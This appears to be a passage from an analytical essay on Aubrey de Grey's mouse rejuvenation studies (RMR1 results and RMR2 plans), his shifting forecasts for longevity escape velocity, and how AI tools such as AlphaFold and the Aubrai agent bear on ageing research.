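The experiment departed from the plan in several ways. The mice were 19 months old at the start instead of 18, which probably made little difference. The change in dosing matters more. The plan was to give at least two rounds of stem cells, and to give telomerase every month for life, as in the study de Grey was copying, where treated mice lived 41% longer than controls. But de Grey reported in May 2023 that all three "one-time treatments" were complete, and the mice got no more of them. A weak result from telomerase in RMR1 is therefore little evidence of how well monthly doses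 would work.

The senolytic had the worst results. In pilot tests, the liquid used to inject it caused peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, so the staff switched to giving it through a tube into the stomach. Given alone, the drug then did not significantly extend lifespan. *In the Footsteps of "Robust Mouse Rejuvenation"* (Yabluchanskiy, 2026) notes that de Grey has publicly called it "a bust".

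De Grey suspects that the sugar came off in the gut, and he cites the mice's lack of platelet damage as evidence that little of the drug was working. But the sugar was there to protect platelets, so he would also have seen healthy platelets if the drug had worked as designed. Counting senescent cells in the frozen tissue could show whether the drug worked or whether RMR1 in effect tested only three treatments, but the foundation has not had the money to do the count.

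### What happened to the mice

The LEV Foundation (2024) published the most encouraging figures in a May 2024 update. De Grey compared how long the fully treated and untreated groups had taken to fall to the same level of survival, counting from the start of treatment at 578 days of age. The untreated females had fallen to 45% by day 816, while 45% of the fully treated females were alive at day 973.

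Females: (973 − 578) / (816 − 578) = 395 / 238 = 1.66

Males, at 65% survival: (973 − 578) / (841 − 578) = 395 / 263 = 1.50

A ratio of 2 would have met his target. But 816 days is just under 27 months, so more than half of the untreated females had died well before the 30 months the target assumes. Early deaths among the controls raise the ratio by shrinking its denominator. If the untreated females had reached 45% survival at 30 months, the ratio for the same treated mice would have been only 1.18. Some of the apparent gain may reflect a poor set of controls. The ratios also describe the middle of the survival curve and can't show how long the oldest mice will live.

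The last mouse died on 12 February 2025. In a short report that May, de Grey called the study a "qualified win" (LEV Foundation, 2025). More mice had survived into late life, which raised mean lifespan, but maximum lifespan had not increased radically. The mice gained about four months, less than de Grey had hoped. Researchers had achieved about the same gain decades earlier by restricting calories from 18 months of age, and rapamycin achieves it now.

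Based on the birth dates of the mice, the last survivor must have been between 41 and 43 months old. The target is an average of 42 months, so the typical mouse in a successful study would have to live about as long as the longest-lived of these 1,000.

The two sexes responded very differently, as de Grey described in the LEV Foundation (2024) update of 30 December:

| Group | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
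| Rapamycin only | Almost the same survival as with all four treatments | Worse than all four for most of the study, but the last three outlived every male that got all four |
| The three repair treatments, no rapamycin | Half had died at an age only one week younger than with all four, but the group then died out at about the same age as the untreated mice | Much worse than no treatment at first, but the last five lived unusually long |
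| Senolytic only, telomerase only | No sign of the harm seen in males | Worse than no treatment, by more than de Grey could put down to chance |

### Did the treatments add up?

De Grey told his Dublin audience that the female mice had given a "very clean result" and that the treatments were additive. On his graph, the females with all four treatments are at the top and the untreated ones at the bottom. That shows the combination was better than no treatment, but additivity is a stronger claim. If rapamycin alone would add four months of life and the repair treatments alone would add three, an additive combination would add seven and a synergistic one more than seven.

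The females did not show this pattern. Rapamycin alone worked almost as well as all four treatments together, and the three repair treatments without rapamycin did too until half the mice had died, so the effects of rapamycin and the repair treatments overlapped.

The results in males support de Grey better. Males given all four treatments did better than those given rapamycin alone for most of the study, even though males given the other three without rapamycin initially did worse than untreated males. If that effect is real, the treatments are synergistic. De Grey suggests that rapamycin steadies the metabolism enough for mice to tolerate aggressive repair. That idea is reasonable to test next, but he thought of it after seeing the results, and it applies to only one sex. In Dublin he said he would not pretend to have a real explanation for the males' ups and downs.

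The groups were small for detecting slight differences between treatments. The plan was to kill 12 of the 50 mice in each group for their tissue, leaving 38 to die naturally. If ages at death within a group have a standard deviation of four months, the difference between two group averages has a margin of error of nearly two months. That is precise enough to tell a four-month gain from none, but not to rank two treatments whose effects differ by a month. Maximum lifespan is even harder to compare, because the longest-lived tenth of 38 mice is about four animals.

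De Grey put it down to chance that the last six males on all four treatments died within a couple of weeks of one another, and added that he would be happier with 500 mice per group. Yet he wrote that the late collapse among females not given rapamycin, which was seen in groups of the same size, "screams" that repair had worked and then worn off.

Even if the collapse is real, another explanation is that the treatments dealt with some causes of death and the mice then died of the others. De Grey gave this explanation before the results came in. If it is right, new kinds of treatment would help, whereas repeating the doses would help if the benefit had worn off.

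A proper statistical analysis might narrow this down. In May 2025 de Grey said the analysis was late because the foundation's data scientists had other commitments. His fullest account since then relies on preliminary analysis and describes the main differences in words and curves, without margins of error. The staff also tested the animals' strength, memory and hearing, and are still analyzing the data. A full analysis of the frozen tissue would cost about $300,000, but it could start with $50,000 to $100,000.

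The LEV Foundation posted survival curves throughout the study, making it more open than most laboratories. But as of June 2026, it had not announced a formal paper on the results on its website. A peer-reviewed paper from the foundation (Peto and colleagues, 2025) describes its database of earlier lifespan studies in mice and rats.

### Better results from other laboratories

Other groups have had larger gains from simpler combinations. The Lifespan Research Institute's *A Drug Combo Increases Lifespan in Mice by Over 30%* describes a 2025 study of rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug that blocks a pathway cells use to sense nutrients. Trametinib alone lengthened median lifespan by 7% in females and 10% in males. According to the Institute, each of the four groups had 100 to 120 mice of each sex, so the researchers could compare the combination with each drug alone far more reliably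 than de Grey could. An earlier combination of rapamycin and the diabetes drug acarbose lengthened lifespan by 28% in females and 34% in males.

RMR1's four months are about 13% of a 30-month life. The comparison is unfair to de Grey in one way, because the trametinib mice started treatment at six months of age, which gave the drugs over a year longer to act. But *Aubrey de Grey on the Future of Longevity and Aging Research* reports that a single antibody against IL-11, a protein that promotes inflammation, has lengthened average lifespan by 22.5 to 25%. De Grey plans to use it in his next study.

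His supporters argue instead that treatments that repair different kinds of damage should interfere with one another less than drugs that alter metabolism do. Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* cites research by Brian Kennedy, one of the foundation's scientific advisers, in which most combinations of metabolism-altering drugs failed, and presents RMR1 as a contrast. The lifespan results don't yet support this argument. Trametinib and rapamycin both alter metabolism but combine well, and rapamycin was the most dependable treatment in RMR1.

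De Grey's best answer is that such gains will be smaller in people, as he expects of anything that imitates calorie restriction. Linda Partridge, a senior author of the trametinib study, says in the Max Planck Society's *Live longer* that she doesn't expect a similar extension of life in humans but hopes for more years of good health. Nobody knows whether repair carries over to people any better, and experiments on mice alone can't show this.

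### RMR2

De Grey concluded from RMR1 that he needs more treatments and repeated doses. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation Study 2* describes a study of 2,000 mice, with 20 combinations for each sex and 50 mice in each group. He puts the cost at $5 million to $6 million. The eight treatments on the list are:

- fats that resist oxidation
- fresh albumin, the commonest protein in blood plasma
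- mesenchymal stem cells, which can form bone, fat and muscle
- partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that return cells to a more youthful state
- a treatment that blocks IL-11
- a drug that blocks Cdc42, a protein that becomes overactive with age
- a new senolytic
- the hormone oxytocin

The list may still change. De Grey's Dublin version had acarbose and exosomes (tiny packages that stem cells release) instead of oxytocin and the stem cells themselves.

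Several of the eight treatments do not repair damage. The modified fats prevent it, and the treatments aimed at IL-11 and Cdc42 change how cells signal to one another. None of the eight is designed to cut crosslinks, make mitochondrial mutations harmless or digest the junk inside cells. If the mice live to 42 months, de Grey will have shown that combinations can do far more than single treatments. That would be a major result, but most of SENS would remain untested.

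All the mice except the true controls will also get rapamycin and a running wheel, so any gain over the true controls will include the benefit of exercise. It is fairer to compare the treated mice with those that get only rapamycin and the wheel. RMR2 both adds treatments and repeats doses, so it would be unclear which change was responsible for a better result.

Yabluchanskiy predicts that maximum lifespan will hardly change, because a species' genes and physiology limit it. De Grey denies that there is any "magic universal glass ceiling". A clear success would prove Yabluchanskiy wrong, but a failure would leave the question open, since de Grey could say that eight treatments were too few.

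That test is running late. In early 2023 de Grey hoped to begin a new study about every nine months, at $3 million each. At that pace, the sixth would be under way by now. The foundation had largely designed RMR2 by November 2023. It first planned to start in the second half of 2025, then moved the main phase to around the middle of 2026, with significant results expected in 2028. The *Longevity Newsletter* (2026) from VitaDAO, a collective that funds longevity research, repeated those dates in February and reported that pilot studies were under way.

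The main phase does not appear to have begun as of December 2026. In mid-2026, LEV Foundation's *RMR2 Searching for Synergies in Rejuvenation Biotechnology*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, still described the study as "now entering its pilot phase". The foundation reported raising $630,000, including $110,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $400,000 from two private donors. Even if all of it went to RMR2, it would cover about an eighth of the cost. The Manifund appeal had attracted no bids.

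A European consortium that the foundation helped organise had also applied for a large EU grant for parts of the programme. The application needed at least 4 out of 5 on each of three criteria but got 3.75 for excellence, partly because an evaluator thought the work lacked "radical novelty".

The foundation could halve the number of mice by starting with one sex. But RMR1 took two years from first treatment to last death, so a study that starts in 2027 is unlikely to have final results before 2029.

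## His forecasts and his views on AI, 2004 to 2026

De Grey's forecast for humans starts with the mice. In 2025 he told Doyle that he expected a dramatic mouse result within five years, and that medicine would bring human ageing under control about ten years later. He gave a 50% chance of reaching LEV within 12 to 15 years. He has been naming dates since 2004:

| Year | Forecast | Date implied | Condition |
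|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Effective treatments probably at least 25 years away, possibly 100 | 2029 or later | None stated |
| 2006 | 50% within 25 to 30 years, but it could easily take 100 | 2031–2036 | Good funding for the next ten years |
| 2016 | 50% within 20 to 25 years, with at least a 10% chance of another 100 | 2036–2041 | None stated |
| 2018 | A "very good chance" within 20 to 25 years | 2038–2043 | Speed depends on money |
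| 2019 | 50% by "2035 or so" | 2035 | None stated |
| 2021 | 50% in as little as 15 years | 2036 | None stated |
| 2025 | 50% within 12 to 15 years | 2037–2040 | None stated |
| 2026 | 50% within 12 to 15 years | 2038–2041 | None stated |

The first forecast comes from the PLoS Biology essay in which de Grey defined escape velocity, and the second from his talk at the Singularity Summit. He gave the 2016 odds in an interview with a magazine for actuaries, which Fight Aging! excerpts in *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*. He gave the 2018 estimate to Yuri Deigin in *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*.

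In 2019 he became more optimistic, cutting his forecast from 20 years to 18 because of growing evidence that the different kinds of damage influence one another, according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*. The 2035 date is in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation* (2019). In 2021, *Defeating Aging by 2036*, from his then employer SENS Research Foundation, credited the world's response to COVID with helping to shape his forecast. The latest figure comes from his interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, apparently in August 2026.

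Between 2006 and 2026, de Grey's 50% date moved five to seven years later, from 2031–2036 to 2038–2041. The expected wait shrank by 13 to 15 years in those 20 years. At that pace, the remaining 12 to 15 years would take 18 to 20, and the 50% date would fall in the mid-2040s. But most of the delay arose before 2016, when his range was already 2036–2041, and the date has changed little since.

### Does missing money excuse the delay?

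De Grey's 2006 forecast assumed that good funding over the next ten years would prove the concept, and by his standards that funding never came. His figures in the interview with Deigin allow a rough estimate of how much the shortage slowed research. With a billion dollars in the bank, he said, researchers would make three years' progress in the first year, two in the second and one and a half in the third. The advantage shrinks because progress attracts other money anyway.

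He said this would bring the defeat of ageing forward by about ten years, but his own figures add up to less. The gains in the first three years are two years, one year and six months, and if they keep halving, the total is four years. So the shortage may explain all of the slip or only part of it.

Good funding is harder to define. In 2016 a reader called Barbara T. complained on Fight Aging! that de Grey had been saying for at least a decade that control of ageing was 25 years away, despite discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing. The site's author replied that the forecast had always assumed a large budget. She answered that nobody counts the money behind CRISPR as SENS funding, although it will help SENS greatly.

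Her objection has grown stronger. De Grey told Doyle that Jeff Bezos had put $3 billion into the company Altos Labs, and he told the Indian magazine The Week in 2026 that Altos had used its funds effectively. He also said Google's founders had wasted billions on their company Calico by ignoring experts like him. In his 2004 mouse forecast he at least specified a yearly sum, but if he can decide afterwards which spending counts, he can use the funding condition to excuse any missed date.

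Even without conditions, a single 50% forecast is nearly impossible to refute, because a miss is as likely as a hit. LEV would also be hard to recognise when it arrived. De Grey told The Week that he has never claimed medicine will completely solve ageing within a few decades, only that it has a chance of adding 20 healthy years and so allowing time for better treatments to be developed. Observers in 2041 could check whether the first treatments worked, but not whether the next ones would come in time. The mouse result he expects by 2030 is much easier to test.

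### The 15-year objection

A new drug takes about 15 years to get from discovery to approval, so a treatment that reaches patients by 2041 should already exist. De Grey accepts the figure but answers the objection by pointing to COVID, when, he told Doyle, governments abandoned their own rules to get vaccines out quickly. His slogan is "we need to make aging the new COVID." He concedes that governments cut corners and that some people died as a result, but says the vaccines saved vastly more.

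De Grey blames the public for the usual slowness of approvals, since regulators apply laws that voters want. He says one death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 held the whole field back, while the deaths of people waiting for a slow approval never make headlines.

De Grey exaggerates how much faster COVID vaccines were developed. He says no earlier vaccine had taken less than ten years, but the mumps vaccine took about four in the 1960s. Regulation aside, the vaccine trials were also quick because COVID was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months. Ageing kills slowly, so a similar comparison of deaths would take much longer.

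How much this matters depends on how well the treatment works. In a hypothetical trial of 20,000 people aged 60, half of them treated, about 1% of the untreated people would die each year. If the treatment made people biologically 40, their risk of death would fall about sevenfold. After a year, there would be about 100 deaths in the untreated group and 14 in the treated group, which is too large a difference to be chance. If the treatment cut deaths by only a tenth, there would be 100 deaths against 90, a difference that chance could easily produce.

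So the COVID comparison works for the dramatic treatments de Grey predicts, but not for the modest ones that will probably come first. A one-year trial also can't show how long the benefit lasts, or whether the new stem cells cause cancer a decade later.

### From the singularity to AlphaFold

De Grey kept in touch with AI research after he left it. By 2006 he was advising the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group concerned with machines that could redesign themselves to become ever smarter. The "singularity" is the point when technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows. In his summit talk he said such machines might speed up medicine. But he was not sure the singularity would be a good thing, and suggested that progress could be "too fast". He supported the institute's plan to build "friendly" AI, which would go on valuing people as it improved itself,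 before someone else built a dangerous one by accident. He did not know whether friendly AI was possible, but thought it was worth trying to build.

He kept his forecast for ageing separate from all this. He called LEV much more likely than the singularity, and said he was not qualified to judge other people's dates for advanced AI. He later wrote an essay comparing the singularity with the "Methuselarity", the moment when medicine passes the LEV threshold. The singularity needs progress to keep accelerating, but after the Methuselarity the rate of improvement needed to keep people safe falls, because better treatments leave less damage behind and the remaining damage takes longer to become dangerous.

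In 2009 de Grey doubted that the most powerful kind of self-improving machine could exist. In an interview quoted in Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*, he said that it is easy to write a program that changes a small part of itself, but that a program that can change nearly all of itself may be mathematically impossible. In what appears to be the same interview, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*, he said computing played a "modest but not central role" in his own research. But he thought machines much smarter than people might solve the trickier problems of ageing far faster, so he strongly supported work on them.

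That same year, in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, de Grey (2009) predicted that superintelligent computers would probably arrive within a few decades. This prediction is in tension with his doubts but doesn't contradict them, because people could build a superintelligent machine, with AI helping them at each stage, even if no program could rewrite the whole of itself.

His recent comments are more practical. According to the episode notes in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Future of Aging*, he describes how AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is speeding up the fight against ageing. He also explains why AI can't replace missing biological experiments, according to McCormack's notes. According to Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years*, he warns that simulations, even of a single cell, can mislead without new laboratory data. In the condensed transcript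 of True Life Podcast's *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, he says AI is making biohacking more useful by finding patterns across thousands of people's self-experiments.

None of this has visibly brought his forecast forward. In 2021 he gave even odds of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036, and after five years of rapid progress in AI his date is two to five years later. When he defended his timeline to Doyle, he talked about mice and COVID, and mentioned automation only as the reason half of today's jobs would disappear. AI may have prevented a longer delay, but he has not said so.

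### What AI can speed up

To develop a treatment for ageing, researchers must choose a target, design something that acts on it, test it in animals and then test it in people. AI helps most with the first two steps.

A guest on the podcast Health Longevity Secrets said his team could simulate in one year what would take a laboratory about three centuries. Such simulations could help researchers choose targets, if the predictions are right often enough to be worth testing. De Grey gains less from this than most researchers because he settled on his targets more than 20 years ago.

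AI would be more useful to him for choosing combinations of treatments. Eight treatments can be combined in 256 ways, including giving none. Testing them all in both sexes, with 50 mice per group, would take 25,600 mice. De Grey told Freethink that each mouse costs about $350, so the animals alone would cost about $9 million. RMR2 will cover only 20 combinations, so a program that could predict the results of the others would be very valuable.

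Such a program would need data to learn from. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026), the LEV Foundation's executive director, argues that a lack of data holds ageing research back more than any weakness in AI does. He points out that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that researchers had collected over five decades, and he expects the foundation's mouse studies to provide the training data for ageing. But AlphaFold had more than 100,000 structures to learn from, and RMR1 and RMR2 together would provide 60 groups of mice. Tissue samples would add detail about each animal, but not more combinations.

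AI has already changed the design stage. Fortune (2024) reports that the drug company Insilico Medicine uses AlphaFold. Similar tools could help with the parts of SENS that need new enzymes. De Grey told Deigin in 2018 that a Yale team he funded had found half a dozen enzymes that might break glucosepane, a crosslink that stiffens tissue. The team first had to learn how to make glucosepane cheaply and in quantity. In 2026 he told The Week that restoring tissue elasticity was still one of the two hardest problems, along with mitochondrial mutations. Protein design could shorten the search for a better enzyme, but researchers would still have to get it into old, stiff tissue without harming anything else.

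The animals then have to age, so a lifespan study that starts with middle-aged mice takes about two years, however quickly a computer designed the treatments. Researchers could save time if AI could predict lifespan from early blood or tissue samples, but they would first have to check its predictions against mice that had lived out their lives. VitaDAO (2026) reported in February that a new test called LongevityBench had revealed weaknesses in how AI models handle the biology of ageing.

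Trials in people are the longest part of developing a drug. If choosing and designing a drug took five of the 15 years to approval, and AI cut those five years to one, the drug would still need 11 years. De Grey relies on COVID for his timeline because emergency rules could shorten the later stages, where AI saves the least time.

### Aubrai

De Grey uses AI himself. In August 2025 his foundation and two partners, VitaDAO and Bio Protocol, launched Aubrai, an AI agent that answers questions about ageing, suggests hypotheses and helps plan experiments. Its developers trained it on the scientific literature and his unpublished laboratory data. VitaDAO's *Aubrai* (2025) gives the project's funding as $75,000. De Grey says in London Loves Business that Aubrai "actively helps researchers turn discoveries into real-world therapeutics". Aubrai's first public post, according to the LEV Foundation,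 was titled "RMR2 should be funded".

According to VitaDAO's newsletter, Aubrai can work on a question for up to eight hours without help, and it ranked first on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. It answered just under 49% of the open-ended questions correctly, and 64% when the questions were multiple choice, so it is useful as an assistant but not reliable enough to work unsupervised.

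Aubrai has produced ideas, but its makers have not reported a laboratory result from any of them. VitaDAO described "a growing pipeline of ideas ready for experimental validation", and the foundation says some interesting ones fall outside its mouse programme. To fund tests of these ideas, VitaDAO invited proposals, and those de Grey chose as the best would be eligible for up to $100,000 each. VitaDAO also uses Aubrai to question applicants to its start-up programme about gaps in their plans.

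### People who expect AI to be faster

Others expect much more from AI. The Week reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts humans will reach LEV in the early 2030s by merging with AI and using biotechnology and tiny medical machines. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told a Fortune conference that only AI could radically extend the average lifespan. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz appears in FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, whose topics include "Why the next 10 years may add 50 to your lifespan". If that means lifespan would grow by 50 years in ten, it is five times the pace LEV requires.

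According to the same page, AI could cut the time needed to form hypotheses, analyse data and plan experiments from years to hours. It may well do so, but those tasks all come before the slow stages. For Kurzweil to be right, treatments for the whole body would have to be well into human trials within a few years. VitaDAO reported in February 2026 that the first human trial of partial reprogramming, one of the most ambitious approaches, had just received permission to begin. That trial treats the eye and aims to restore sight.

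Kurzweil's supporters can reply that a superintelligent AI would find a route nobody has thought of. It might find a shorter one, but nobody can sensibly predict when a method that doesn't exist yet will arrive. The blogger Michael Chinen (2026) writes that AI was long the "black sheep" of longevity research because it offered no concrete path beyond the belief that AI geniuses would find one. He adds that it has been gaining favour as AI gets better at coding and engineering.

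Wood, de Grey's colleague, is more cautious than either man. He thinks robust mouse rejuvenation is more likely to come from a third study, finished by the end of 2030, than from RMR2. In his scenario, treatments available in 2035 take at least five years off people's biological age, and those available in 2040 take off at least ten. De Grey hopes for 20 years at about the same time.

Even Wood's figures would only just reach the LEV threshold if they are counted from the age people would have been without treatment. Someone aged 60 in 2035 would go back to 55, and five years later, at 65, would go back to 55 again.

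### Could old mice make AI safer?

Wood also argues that paying for the mouse studies would reduce the danger from AI. Some people want superintelligence as soon as possible because they see no other hope of surviving old age. They accept the risk that it kills everyone because they are certain ageing will kill them otherwise, and they count each day's delay as another 100,000 deaths. Wood thinks that if researchers could rejuvenate mice without superintelligence, these people would see another hope of survival and become less willing to accept that risk. He presents this as an addition to AI safety research and regulation.

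Some people do reason this way. De Grey told Deigin that some researchers chose AI because they doubted that biologists like him would succeed. He didn't mind, and said he would be just as happy for them to save his life as for him to save theirs. But Wood offers no evidence of how many such people there are, or whether they determine how fast the leading companies move. He concedes that profit, geopolitics and personal prestige also drive the rush, and extending the lives of mice would weaken none of those motives. Wood also has an interest in the conclusion, since his article asks readers to donate to the foundation he runs.

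A successful experiment could instead give AI developers a stronger reason to hurry. De Grey wants the results in mice to end people's resignation to ageing. Developers who saw mice live to 42 months might decide that a cure for humans was within reach, and that three million people were dying every month without it.
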